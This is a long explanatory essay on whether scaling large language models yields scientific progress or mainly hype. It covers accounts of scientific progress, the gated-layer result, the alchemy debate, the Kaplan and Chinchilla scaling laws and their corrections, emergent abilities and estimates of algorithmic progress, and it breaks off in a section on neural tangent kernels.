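# Is the Scaling of Large Language Models Producing Scientific Progress or Mainly Hype and Incremental Papers?

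## What is the dispute, and what would count as scientific progress?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, start out random. During training, a program hides the next word of a passage, compares the network's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real word more probable. "Large" refers to the number of parameters, which is in the billions and possibly trillions for the biggest models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Almost all large language models use the Transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for machine translation.

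Developers call this long first phase pre-training, and they track it by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Post-training then shapes how the model answers questions and carries out tasks, producing a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its training data or its compute, the number of arithmetic operations devoted to it. Since 2020, when researchers at OpenAI published formulas that predict the loss from these quantities, much of AI research has focused on models that improve in this way. Some researchers think this work has produced lasting knowledge, or at least the beginnings of it, while others see fashionable papers, small changes and inflated test scores.

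Part of the dispute concerns how the field publishes. AI researchers rely less on journals than on a few large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018) and ICML, where volunteers review each submission, usually in a single round. Most researchers also post a preprint on the server arXiv before peer review, so colleagues may build on a result months before any reviewer has accepted it. To show that a method works, researchers typically run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and compare its score with that of an existing method, called the baseline. The statistician Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* that the field judges contributions mainly by how they change one score on a well-known test set.

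### Four kinds of progress

"Progress" can mean at least four things here: models become more capable, researchers understand them better, people use them to make discoveries in fields such as mathematics or chemistry, and the research literature grows. Any one of these can happen without the others.

The best example of capability without understanding is a small change to the Transformer that Shazeer tested at Google in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Each layer of a Transformer contains a feed-forward network, which multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix W₁, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂. Shazeer replaced the opening step with a "gated" one, which multiplies x by two different matrices, passes one result through a simple curve, and multiplies the two results together entry by entry. To offset the extra matrix and hold parameters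 and compute constant, Shazeer cut the layer's width from 3,072 to 2,048. After 524,288 training steps, the loss on unseen text was 1.677 for the ordinary layer and 1.633 for the best gated one. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, the improved model gives each correct piece of text about 4.5 per cent more probability on average. The gain is small but real. In shorter runs, which Shazeer repeated four times to measure chance variation, the gap was about ten times that variation. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), a later comparison of many such changes, found the gain again, with a final loss of 1.807 for the gated layer against 1.865 for the ordinary one.

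Shazeer offered no explanation for why gated layers work: "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Developers adopted them anyway, and they are now standard in openly available language models.

A partial explanation of why gating helps came in 2026, six years after gating had improved language models, and it did not itself make any model better. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses very wide networks with only two layers, where the mathematics is tractable. It studies a matrix that records, for each pair of training examples, how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. The condition number κ is the ratio of this matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. After t steps, the error on the training data is at most (1 − 1/κ)^t times the initial error, so a smaller κ means faster training. For n random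 examples of d numbers each, with n larger than d + 1, κ grows like n/d in the ordinary network and like n/d² in the gated one. The gate therefore speeds up training, but in the paper's experiments it does little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The proof covers only a simplified network, so applying it to a full language model is an extrapolation. Even so, the result adds to what was known about gating in 2020.

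Researchers can make discoveries with an existing model. Suppose a chemist asks a model released last year a question, and the reply leads to a compound that works. Chemistry has gained something, but the model's parameters have not changed and nobody understands the model any better. If the chemist's employer keeps the compound secret, the literature does not grow either. Prediction can also improve without any discovery. McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that many incompatible mechanisms can fit the same observations equally well, so a model can predict accurately without having identified the mechanism. In McCormick's view, language models add another hazard because they tend to merge the rival explanations into one fluent story.

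A research literature can grow for years without much progress. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) cites an example from information retrieval, the research behind search engines. A 2009 study by Timothy Armstrong and co-authors found that many papers in the field had reported improvements, but researchers kept comparing their methods with the same weak baselines, and the improvements did not add up to meaningful gains.

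### What philosophers count as scientific progress

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which changes make a science better. Finnur Dellsén's survey of the debate, *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts*, restricts the question to cognitive progress, meaning improvement in how science represents the world. More funding or better training for scientists may bring about such progress without being an instance of it. Growth of the literature is not enough to show progress either, because a thousand new papers may promote it, but whether they constitute any depends on what they contain. Greater capability is a harder case, and Shazeer's gated layer, as it stood in 2020, is a convenient test case for the accounts.

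Larry Laudan, building on Thomas Kuhn, held that science progresses when its theories become more effective at solving problems. The research tradition determines which problems count, how much each one matters and what would solve it. Machine learning researchers in 2020 certainly treated lowering the loss with the same compute as a problem, so Shazeer solved one by the field's own standards. On a stricter reading he did not, because Laudan's empirical problems are questions about why things behave as they do, and solving one comes close to explaining something. Shazeer did not explain his result, which left the field with a new unsolved problem.

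Alexander Bird used a medieval example to argue against Laudan's view that a tradition can set its own problems. The scholar Nicole d'Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory of why it does so would have solved a problem as Oresme saw it, although there was nothing to explain. The objection also applies to benchmarks, because a field that cares about a test can keep "solving" it indefinitely even if the test measures nothing of interest. Laudan's defence was that we have no independent access to truth, so if progress required truth, we couldn't tell whether science is progressing at all.

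In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) himself holds that progress is precisely the accumulation of knowledge. Knowledge here requires a true belief that is justified by evidence. For example, it is true that this gated layer gives a lower loss on this task at equal size and compute. Shazeer believed it, and the repeated short runs gave decent grounds for it, which the 2021 comparison strengthened. So the gated layer counts as progress even though nobody could say why it worked. A real improvement that its inventor found by luck and never properly tested would not count.

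The problem with defining progress as added knowledge is that nearly all honest research qualifies. Bird accepts that counting the grains of sand on a stretch of beach would add to scientific knowledge, and so to progress, though only slightly. A critic of AI papers can therefore agree that they contribute to progress and still complain that they contribute very little.

In *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016), Dellsén uses that example to argue for a more demanding standard, under which science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world than before. A true but accidental correlation, such as the one between storks and births around Berlin, adds knowledge but not understanding. Einstein's 1905 explanation of why small particles jitter in a fluid was a great advance that added understanding but not knowledge, because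 he lacked good evidence at the time for either the underlying theory of heat or the details of the motion.

Prediction counts for Dellsén even without explanation. Someone who can forecast the weather from many different barometer readings partly understands the weather, though one lucky forecast would not be enough. By this measure Shazeer's paper alone contributed very little. Engineers who later learned when gating would help gained partial understanding, and Lyu and colleagues added a piece of the explanation. (A further account, which Karl Popper began and Ilkka Niiniluoto developed, equates progress with theories getting closer to the truth. It sides roughly with Bird here, since a correct observation was added and nothing false came with it.)

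Readers can judge the research on language models without choosing among these accounts, but it helps to notice which one a speaker is using. Defenders of the field tend to point to problems solved, as Laudan would, while many of its critics ask what anyone can now explain. The two groups can agree on every fact about the gated layer and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is progress.

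### Hype and incremental work

Critics often use "hype" and "incremental" as insults. The words are useful as descriptions only if they have definitions that a paper or product could fail to meet.

Hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence for it, regardless of how important the result is. For a single paper, we can check for hype by comparing the abstract with the results. MIDAS's *Measuring AI Hype* describes a project by Jingyi Qiu, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, who is trying to do this across the scientific literature. Qiu first asked a language model to rate how far abstracts overstated their findings, but this approach failed. For a whole technology, we can compare what people believe it can do with what it does when tested. Thais uses hype in a similar sense in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, and worries that overestimated capabilities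 expose the public to harmful products and narrow the directions of research.

Incremental work changes one or a few parts of an existing method and keeps the rest. To judge it, we need to know whether the gain is larger than the variation between runs, and whether it survives a well-tuned baseline and a change of setting. Some gains do survive, including that of the gated layer, a very incremental change whose advantage held up in a 2021 comparison. In the same comparison, replacing the layer's simple curve with another one, Swish, left the final loss unchanged at 1.865, and a third curve, ELU, raised it to 1.942. Other gains do not hold up when checked. Lipton and Steinhardt describe work by Gábor Melis and colleagues on a series of published improvements to language models, which the original papers had credited to new architectures. Melis and colleagues found that the gains came from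 better tuning of the training settings, and that a design hardly altered since 1997 did best when all the models were tuned equally.

Small steps can be very valuable in science. Kuhn gave the name "normal science" to research that accepts a shared framework and works through the puzzles it poses, and he thought that most science is of this kind. Such work makes results precise enough for a real anomaly to stand out. Diaz-Rodriguez cites Kuhn for the view that major advances often come from chains of small, conceptually clear steps, and fears that reviewers who insist on huge experiments will discard them. But normal science depends on such chains, in which later researchers can use or contradict what earlier ones found, and these were missing in the information-retrieval case.

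### The alchemy dispute

Researchers had this argument before large language models existed. At the NIPS conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted a test-of-time award with Benjamin Recht for an earlier paper and used the speech to attack the field's habits. "Machine learning has become alchemy," Rahimi said, according to Synced (2017), a technology news site. Alchemists made useful discoveries but could not explain why their recipes worked.

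Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He argued that theorists rarely take up a messy phenomenon until it has practical importance. He also thought the criticism dangerous. Researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years because no theory guaranteed that they would train properly, despite ample evidence that they worked. LeCun compared keeping to methods with a good theory to searching for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

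The two sides were closer than the tone suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and asked for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that newcomers could learn from. Recht's follow-up post, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), explained that rigour meant better experiments more than it meant mathematics. Physicists run controlled experiments to explain a complex system, while machine learning researchers, in Recht's description, too often try things until something beats the benchmark. LeCun's examples do show that useful devices can precede theory, which is a reason not to ban methods we cannot explain. They are less reassuring about whether theory will follow, because they come from technologies whose theory did eventually arrive, and they don't show how long it will take or who will do the work. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*,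 a blog post from early 2018, offered a more hopeful precedent in cryptography, which it likened to alchemy in the period before Claude Shannon and the inventors of public-key methods.

Lipton and Steinhardt made the complaint more specific in July 2018 by describing four habits. Authors present speculation as explanation, fail to find out which of their changes produced a gain, add mathematics that impresses without clarifying, and use loaded words. Batch normalisation, a technique that makes networks easier to train, is an example of the first habit. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift" but never defined the term precisely enough to test, and later authors repeated the explanation as established fact. For the mathematics, they cite the paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used training method. The paper included a theorem whose proof turned out to be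 wrong, although the method still worked. Their example of loaded language is "reading comprehension", which was once a grand challenge of AI but by 2018 had become a name for accurate prediction on particular datasets. On one such dataset, other researchers found that 73 per cent of the questions could be answered from a single sentence of the article.

Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that these habits came from complacency after a run of successes, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and attention from journalists and investors, but they said they were speculating. They picked their examples, several from their own papers, and counted nothing, so they showed that the habits exist but not how common they were or whether they were spreading. They also reported the best objection they had heard, that a fast, noisy literature may get further than a slow and careful one. The 2012 paper that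 set off the deep learning boom combined several techniques without testing them separately, and some later proved unnecessary, but running those tests first might not have been worth the delay. They replied that such checks usually take a few extra days, and that many papers behind the field's success had been careful experimental studies. They also did not think the problem was new. In 1976 Drew McDermott had warned AI researchers that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble."

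### Who holds what now

The debate over language models is hard to follow partly because its participants are answering different questions. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come closest to the "mainly hype" position. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, they argue that hype has accompanied AI research since it began in the 1950s. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI has extraordinary capabilities but argues that the field reached them by trial and error, without the scientific foundations of a mature discipline. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think those foundations are now emerging, though they call present understanding "primitive".

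*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) analyses scientific writing and finds that the models have so far had limited systemic impact on science. In *Large language models are not the problem*, the astronomer Peiris (2026) blames thin, incremental papers on how science rewards researchers, and says the same faults existed well before ChatGPT. LeCun, who in 2017 defended building first and explaining later, now criticises the current approach. According to a post on an AI learning forum, *Yann LeCun lecture*, he argued in a recent talk that language models are a dead end for reaching human-level AI.

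## What has scaling taught researchers, and does it still pay?

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and recorded the loss each time. The loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of a quantity, such as the number of parameters, multiplies the loss by the same factor. When data was plentiful, each doubling of the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. The shape of the network mattered much less. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss.

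The trend is very regular but shallow. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so halving the loss would take roughly a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

A small fall in loss can still make a large difference to what a model writes. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* recounts that when OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, its text was clearly better than GPT-2's and showed signs of concepts that were beyond the smaller model. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, records most observers' surprise that such a large increase in size had not run into diminishing returns.

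Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's later model Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

### The Chinchilla formula

This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They tested this by using Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

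Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because several words can reasonably follow the same passage. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training text. A and B set how large these added losses are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

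For Chinchilla, N^α is about 4,870, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. D^β is about 2,520, which makes the data penalty 0.163. Adding these to 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or about 5.9 × 10²³. If we use ten times as much compute and split the increase evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to about 1.86.

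Ten times the compute has therefore lowered the loss by 0.07, which means the model gives each correct token about 7 per cent more probability on average. The next tenfold increase would lower it by 0.05, and the one after that by less than 0.04. The formula predicts these diminishing returns, so observing them doesn't show that scaling has stopped working.

### Errors in both papers

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed their disagreement with Kaplan mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training, and Kaplan had used the same schedule for every model, however long the run. In 2024 two groups tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the disagreement.

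Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed one thing at a time. They tracked the exponent a in the rule that the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute. Kaplan's methods gave 0.84 on one of their datasets. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer, which Kaplan had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.71. Kaplan had also begun every run with a long warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from a low value, and small models spent most of their useful training in it. Shortening the warm-up gave 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, as Hoffmann had proposed, lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning settings such as the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) for each model size, with the learning rate held constant after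 the warm-up, gave 0.50, which is Hoffmann's figure.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put more weight on how Kaplan counted parameters. Kaplan had excluded embeddings, the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Embeddings make up much of a small model but a negligible share of a huge one. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs with and without embeddings. The exponent was 0.49 with them and 0.74 without, close to Chinchilla's published value of 0.50 and Kaplan's 0.73. In their view, the conflicting advice had led developers to use vast amounts of compute inefficiently.

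Hoffmann's paper contained a mistake as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the colour. The published formula did not fit these points, partly because the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues had also averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. They reported margins of error so narrow that about 600,000 training runs would have been needed to justify them.

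The corrected formula supports the main advice, which was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The faulty formula implied about 70, although Hoffmann's other two methods gave about 20 and Chinchilla itself was trained at about that ratio. The corrected formula also predicts smaller gains from further scaling, as repeating the worked example with both sets of constants shows.

| Constants from | Lowest possible loss (E) | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute | Improvement |
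|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 0.07 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.92 | 0.05 |

On the corrected figures, Chinchilla was already within 0.16 of the lowest possible loss, compared with 0.25 on the published ones.

It is embarrassing that the two most influential papers on scaling both had errors, and that correcting them took two years in one case and four in the other. But later researchers found the errors, explained them and agreed on a number. Small steps are worthwhile when they build on each other like this, which they did not do in the search-engine research described earlier. *Skaling* (2026) continues this work by combining features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. In one of its comparisons, the error in predicting larger models fell to about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though the improvement was slight for the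 most distant predictions.

### A law without a mechanism

Chinchilla is the best evidence that scaling laws are real knowledge. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from small training runs that an untried combination of model size and training data would outperform the largest models of the time, and it did. The method works repeatedly and for different compute budgets, so this was more than a lucky forecast, which Dellsén would not count as progress.

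The laws are nevertheless weaker than the word "law" suggests. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their constants depend on how text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the relation between compute and the best achievable loss bends slightly, so fits to very small models give different predictions from fits to larger ones. They also gave a rough theoretical argument for the form of their equation, with an exponent of 1/2 for the size penalty in two-layer networks and a limit of 1/2 for the data penalty. The fitted exponents were 0.34 and 0.28, which the argument does not explain. Theorists have since proposed several explanations.

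Part of the regularity may come from how researchers build the models. Nguyen observes that AI developers optimise their systems directly for the measures they use to judge them. The loss is an extreme case, since pre-training works by reducing it. Even so, improvement is not automatic. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, disputes the common belief that scaling laws are trivial, and admits that practitioners often know what works without understanding it well in theory.

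*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that a model's error falls as a power of compute, and an experiment could refute it. The second is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. The paper argues that no experiment could refute this second claim, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

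### Abilities that appear suddenly

The second claim draws heavily on *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the results of small models, and that further scaling might therefore produce more of them.

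Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring method. If a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent and then 60 per cent. A test that gives credit only for fully correct answers will therefore show a long flat stretch followed by a leap, even though the model improved steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with scores that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

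They accepted that some jumps might be real and encouraged researchers to look inside the models, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). That paper looked inside small models and reports abrupt changes, though it is hard to know how far this applies to models thousands of times larger.

Schaeffer convincingly explains why the curves look as they do, but the argument is less useful for forecasting. A user who needs a correct ten-token answer gets little from a model that is right 0.1 per cent of the time, so the leap is real for that user. Predicting when it will come requires a curve of p against compute for that task, and the Chinchilla formula gives only an average over all kinds of text. A developer who measures partial success on small models may be able to draw such a curve, but has to know in advance which ability to measure.

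### More compute or better methods?

Models have also improved because researchers found better methods, and the value of the research literature depends partly on how much of the improvement came from those methods. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that a developer in 2023 needed about 1/22,000 of the compute needed in 2012 to bring a language model to the same performance. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

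They began by removing well-known improvements from a small Transformer, one at a time, and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, the individual savings implied a gain of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer, but the combined gain was only 7.9 times.

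Gundlach and colleagues found the missing efficiency when they compared designs at different scales. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widens because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated a gain of 352 times from replacing LSTMs with Transformers and another 3.7 times from following Hoffmann's advice instead of Kaplan's. All the other changes together contributed about 2.6 times. The total gain is roughly 3,360 times. The first two changes account for 88 per cent of it, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

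This result gives some support to the complaint about incremental papers. Researchers have proposed hundreds of small changes to the Transformer since 2017, and those that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including better activation functions like the one in Shazeer's gated layer, saved little compute. The result also shows that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Mixture of experts, a recent technique that uses only part of the network for each token, roughly doubles efficiency compared with an ordinary Transformer at any scale. Across a series of ever larger models of this type, efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

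The extrapolation is the weak point. Gundlach's largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it heroic to extend such experiments by five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The difference at small scale is clear enough, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) overstates the evidence when it treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively shown.

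Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, which may matter more than any of this. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes an experiment that combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The data had improved through larger web scrapes and much more careful filtering.

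These were again very small models, which have no capacity to spare for poor data, and the scores came from fairly easy multiple-choice tests. The podcast's write-up also warns against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of that work stopped large training runs from failing or running out of memory, so its main effect was to let developers use more compute. Efficiency measurements don't capture this, so the small papers on design may have been worth more than Gundlach's figures suggest, but nobody has measured how much.

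Epoch AI compares two existing models trained with about the same compute and finds that OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on a standard exam-style test. It infers from such comparisons that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of several each year. The writer's best guess, including post-training, is a tenfold drop each year, with a range from 2 to 50. The range is wide because companies rarely publish what they spent or which data they used.

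### Does more compute still pay?

The best-known argument for scaling, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, came before the scaling laws. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human expertise. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers' own knowledge of the subject helped at first but later held them back.

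Sutton's lesson is about which methods win over decades, and it doesn't predict what a company will gain from the next tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach's results fit the lesson quite well, since the Transformer is a general method whose main advantage was making better use of compute. They also show that more compute helps only when the method can use it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, describes whether bigger is always better as a decades-old debate in computer science.

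AI companies once had almost unconditional faith in scaling. In late 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "religious level belief" that deep learning improves predictably with scale, as quoted in OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large pre-trained model that disappointed many people. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst who believes that OpenAI found it worse at programming than a smaller model from its competitor Anthropic. Each new GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern in the summer of 2025.

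In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the "age of scaling" had lasted from about 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was returning. He argued that pre-training would run out of data, and did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He saw a deeper problem in that models generalise far worse than people, who can learn to drive as teenagers in about ten hours without anyone grading each attempt. After some readers took this to mean that progress was about to stop, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

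Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research laboratory Cohere Labs, goes further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that the relationship between compute and performance has become highly uncertain. Her examples, which Dubach (2026) also cites in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, include Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that outperforms the older Falcon 180B. The comparison shows that size alone is a poor guide to ability, but it is weaker evidence about compute, because a small model can use a great deal of compute by training on more text. Developers now do this deliberately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained well past that point is cheaper to run for millions of users.

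HEC Paris' *AI Beyond the Scaling Laws* also reports LeCun's doubt that language models alone can reach human-level AI. This objection is different in kind because it could be justified even if every scaling law holds perfectly. A model may get ever closer to the lowest possible loss on text and still lack some ability that text prediction doesn't teach.

### What changed by 2026

Models have improved rapidly since these arguments began, so progress did not end with GPT-4.5. It is much less clear how much of the improvement came from larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 850 times as many as Chinchilla. Yet in its newsletter on software progress, Epoch AI finds that models have recently improved without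 much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely explanation.

Some developers may also have returned to larger models. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has around 10 trillion parameters, more than fifty times as many as GPT-3. This is weak evidence, because the guess is based on the memory capacity of the chips the model probably runs on. If it is roughly right, at least one leading company still found it worthwhile to build a much larger model.

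A growing share of compute goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Sutskever explained that this needs so much compute because the model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and it learns nothing until something grades that solution. He had heard from talk on social media that companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Dwarkesh Podcast's write-up on data attributes many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning.

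Training of this kind also teaches models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to increasing pre-training compute about tenfold. However, the model then uses more compute on every question, which may be worthwhile for a hard mathematics problem but is wasteful for a routine request. Scaling in this form still improves models, but the relation between loss and pre-training compute that Kaplan and Hoffmann measured no longer describes most of the improvement developers are paying for.

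Reinforcement learning needs tasks whose answers a program can check. In an essay on scaling, AI as Normal Technology argued that a related technique, in which a system generates its own training data, suits closed settings such as Go and perhaps programming, but would help much less with open-ended work like translation. The supply of useful data remains a concern for pre-training too. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) suspects that models have barely improved in how much they learn from each example, and that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data instead. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought expects data shortages to slow progress without stopping it.

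Sutskever also complained that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", leaving more companies than ideas. He pointed out that the original Transformer experiments used no more than 64 GPUs from 2017, equivalent to perhaps two of today's, so a good idea should not need an enormous budget. Gundlach's work suggests this may be too hopeful, because an invention whose advantage grows with compute can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment. The Transformer itself became dominant only as people tested it at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed when his interviewer raised this. Researchers with small budgets can still have the next important idea, but they may be unable to run experiments large enough to show its value.

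## Do researchers understand why large language models work?

Researchers only partly understand why large language models work. They can explain how some very small networks reach their answers, and they have traced how larger models perform a few simple skills. They can also predict a model's loss before training it, and several groups have recently proposed explanations for why those predictions work. Nobody can yet fully explain how a language model produces its text.

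### A field split in two

In the position paper introduced earlier, Diaz-Rodriguez argues that research on neural networks has divided into two largely separate kinds of work. In "benchmark-driven engineering", researchers change the model, the data or the training settings and report a higher score. They learn what works but often not why, especially when they make several changes at once. In "idealised theory", researchers prove theorems about simplified networks but seldom make predictions about real ones, so experiments cannot contradict the theory.

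Diaz-Rodriguez also complains of a "complexity premium", in which reviewers take size and intricacy as signs of depth. They see a paper with a huge model or a difficult theorem as serious, and a small experiment that isolates one mechanism as preliminary. As a remedy, Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers start with an idea about how networks learn, work out what observable sign (a "signature") modern models should show if the idea is right, and design an experiment to detect it.

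The paper uses an invented study to show how this would work. Its hypothesis is that the attention layers of a Transformer keep the model on the topic of its prompt, and do so more strongly as the prompt gets longer. If so, the output's similarity to the prompt should rise as the prompt grows from 10 to 200 tokens, but should not rise in the control, a simple network without attention. Diaz-Rodriguez expects reviewers to demand longer prompts and the newest commercial models, which would cost a great deal and reveal little more about the mechanism.

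The point about cost is fair, but the example also shows a weakness in the remedy. A sign is useful only if rival explanations predict something else. Here, many different mechanisms would produce the same rise, because a longer prompt gives any competent model more information about the topic. The control might fail simply because it is a poor language model.

The paper supports its description of the field with examples rather than a count of papers. It lists Chinchilla as benchmark-driven engineering, but Hoffmann and colleagues built the model to test a prediction, although they had no mechanism to explain why the prediction should hold.

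### The infinitely wide network

One real example Diaz-Rodriguez gives is the neural tangent kernel, which began as pure theory. A network's output depends on its parameters in a complicated way, but if the parameters change only slightly, the output changes almost in proportion, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Replacing the curve with a straight line gives a "linearised" network, whose entire training mathematicians can calculate in advance.

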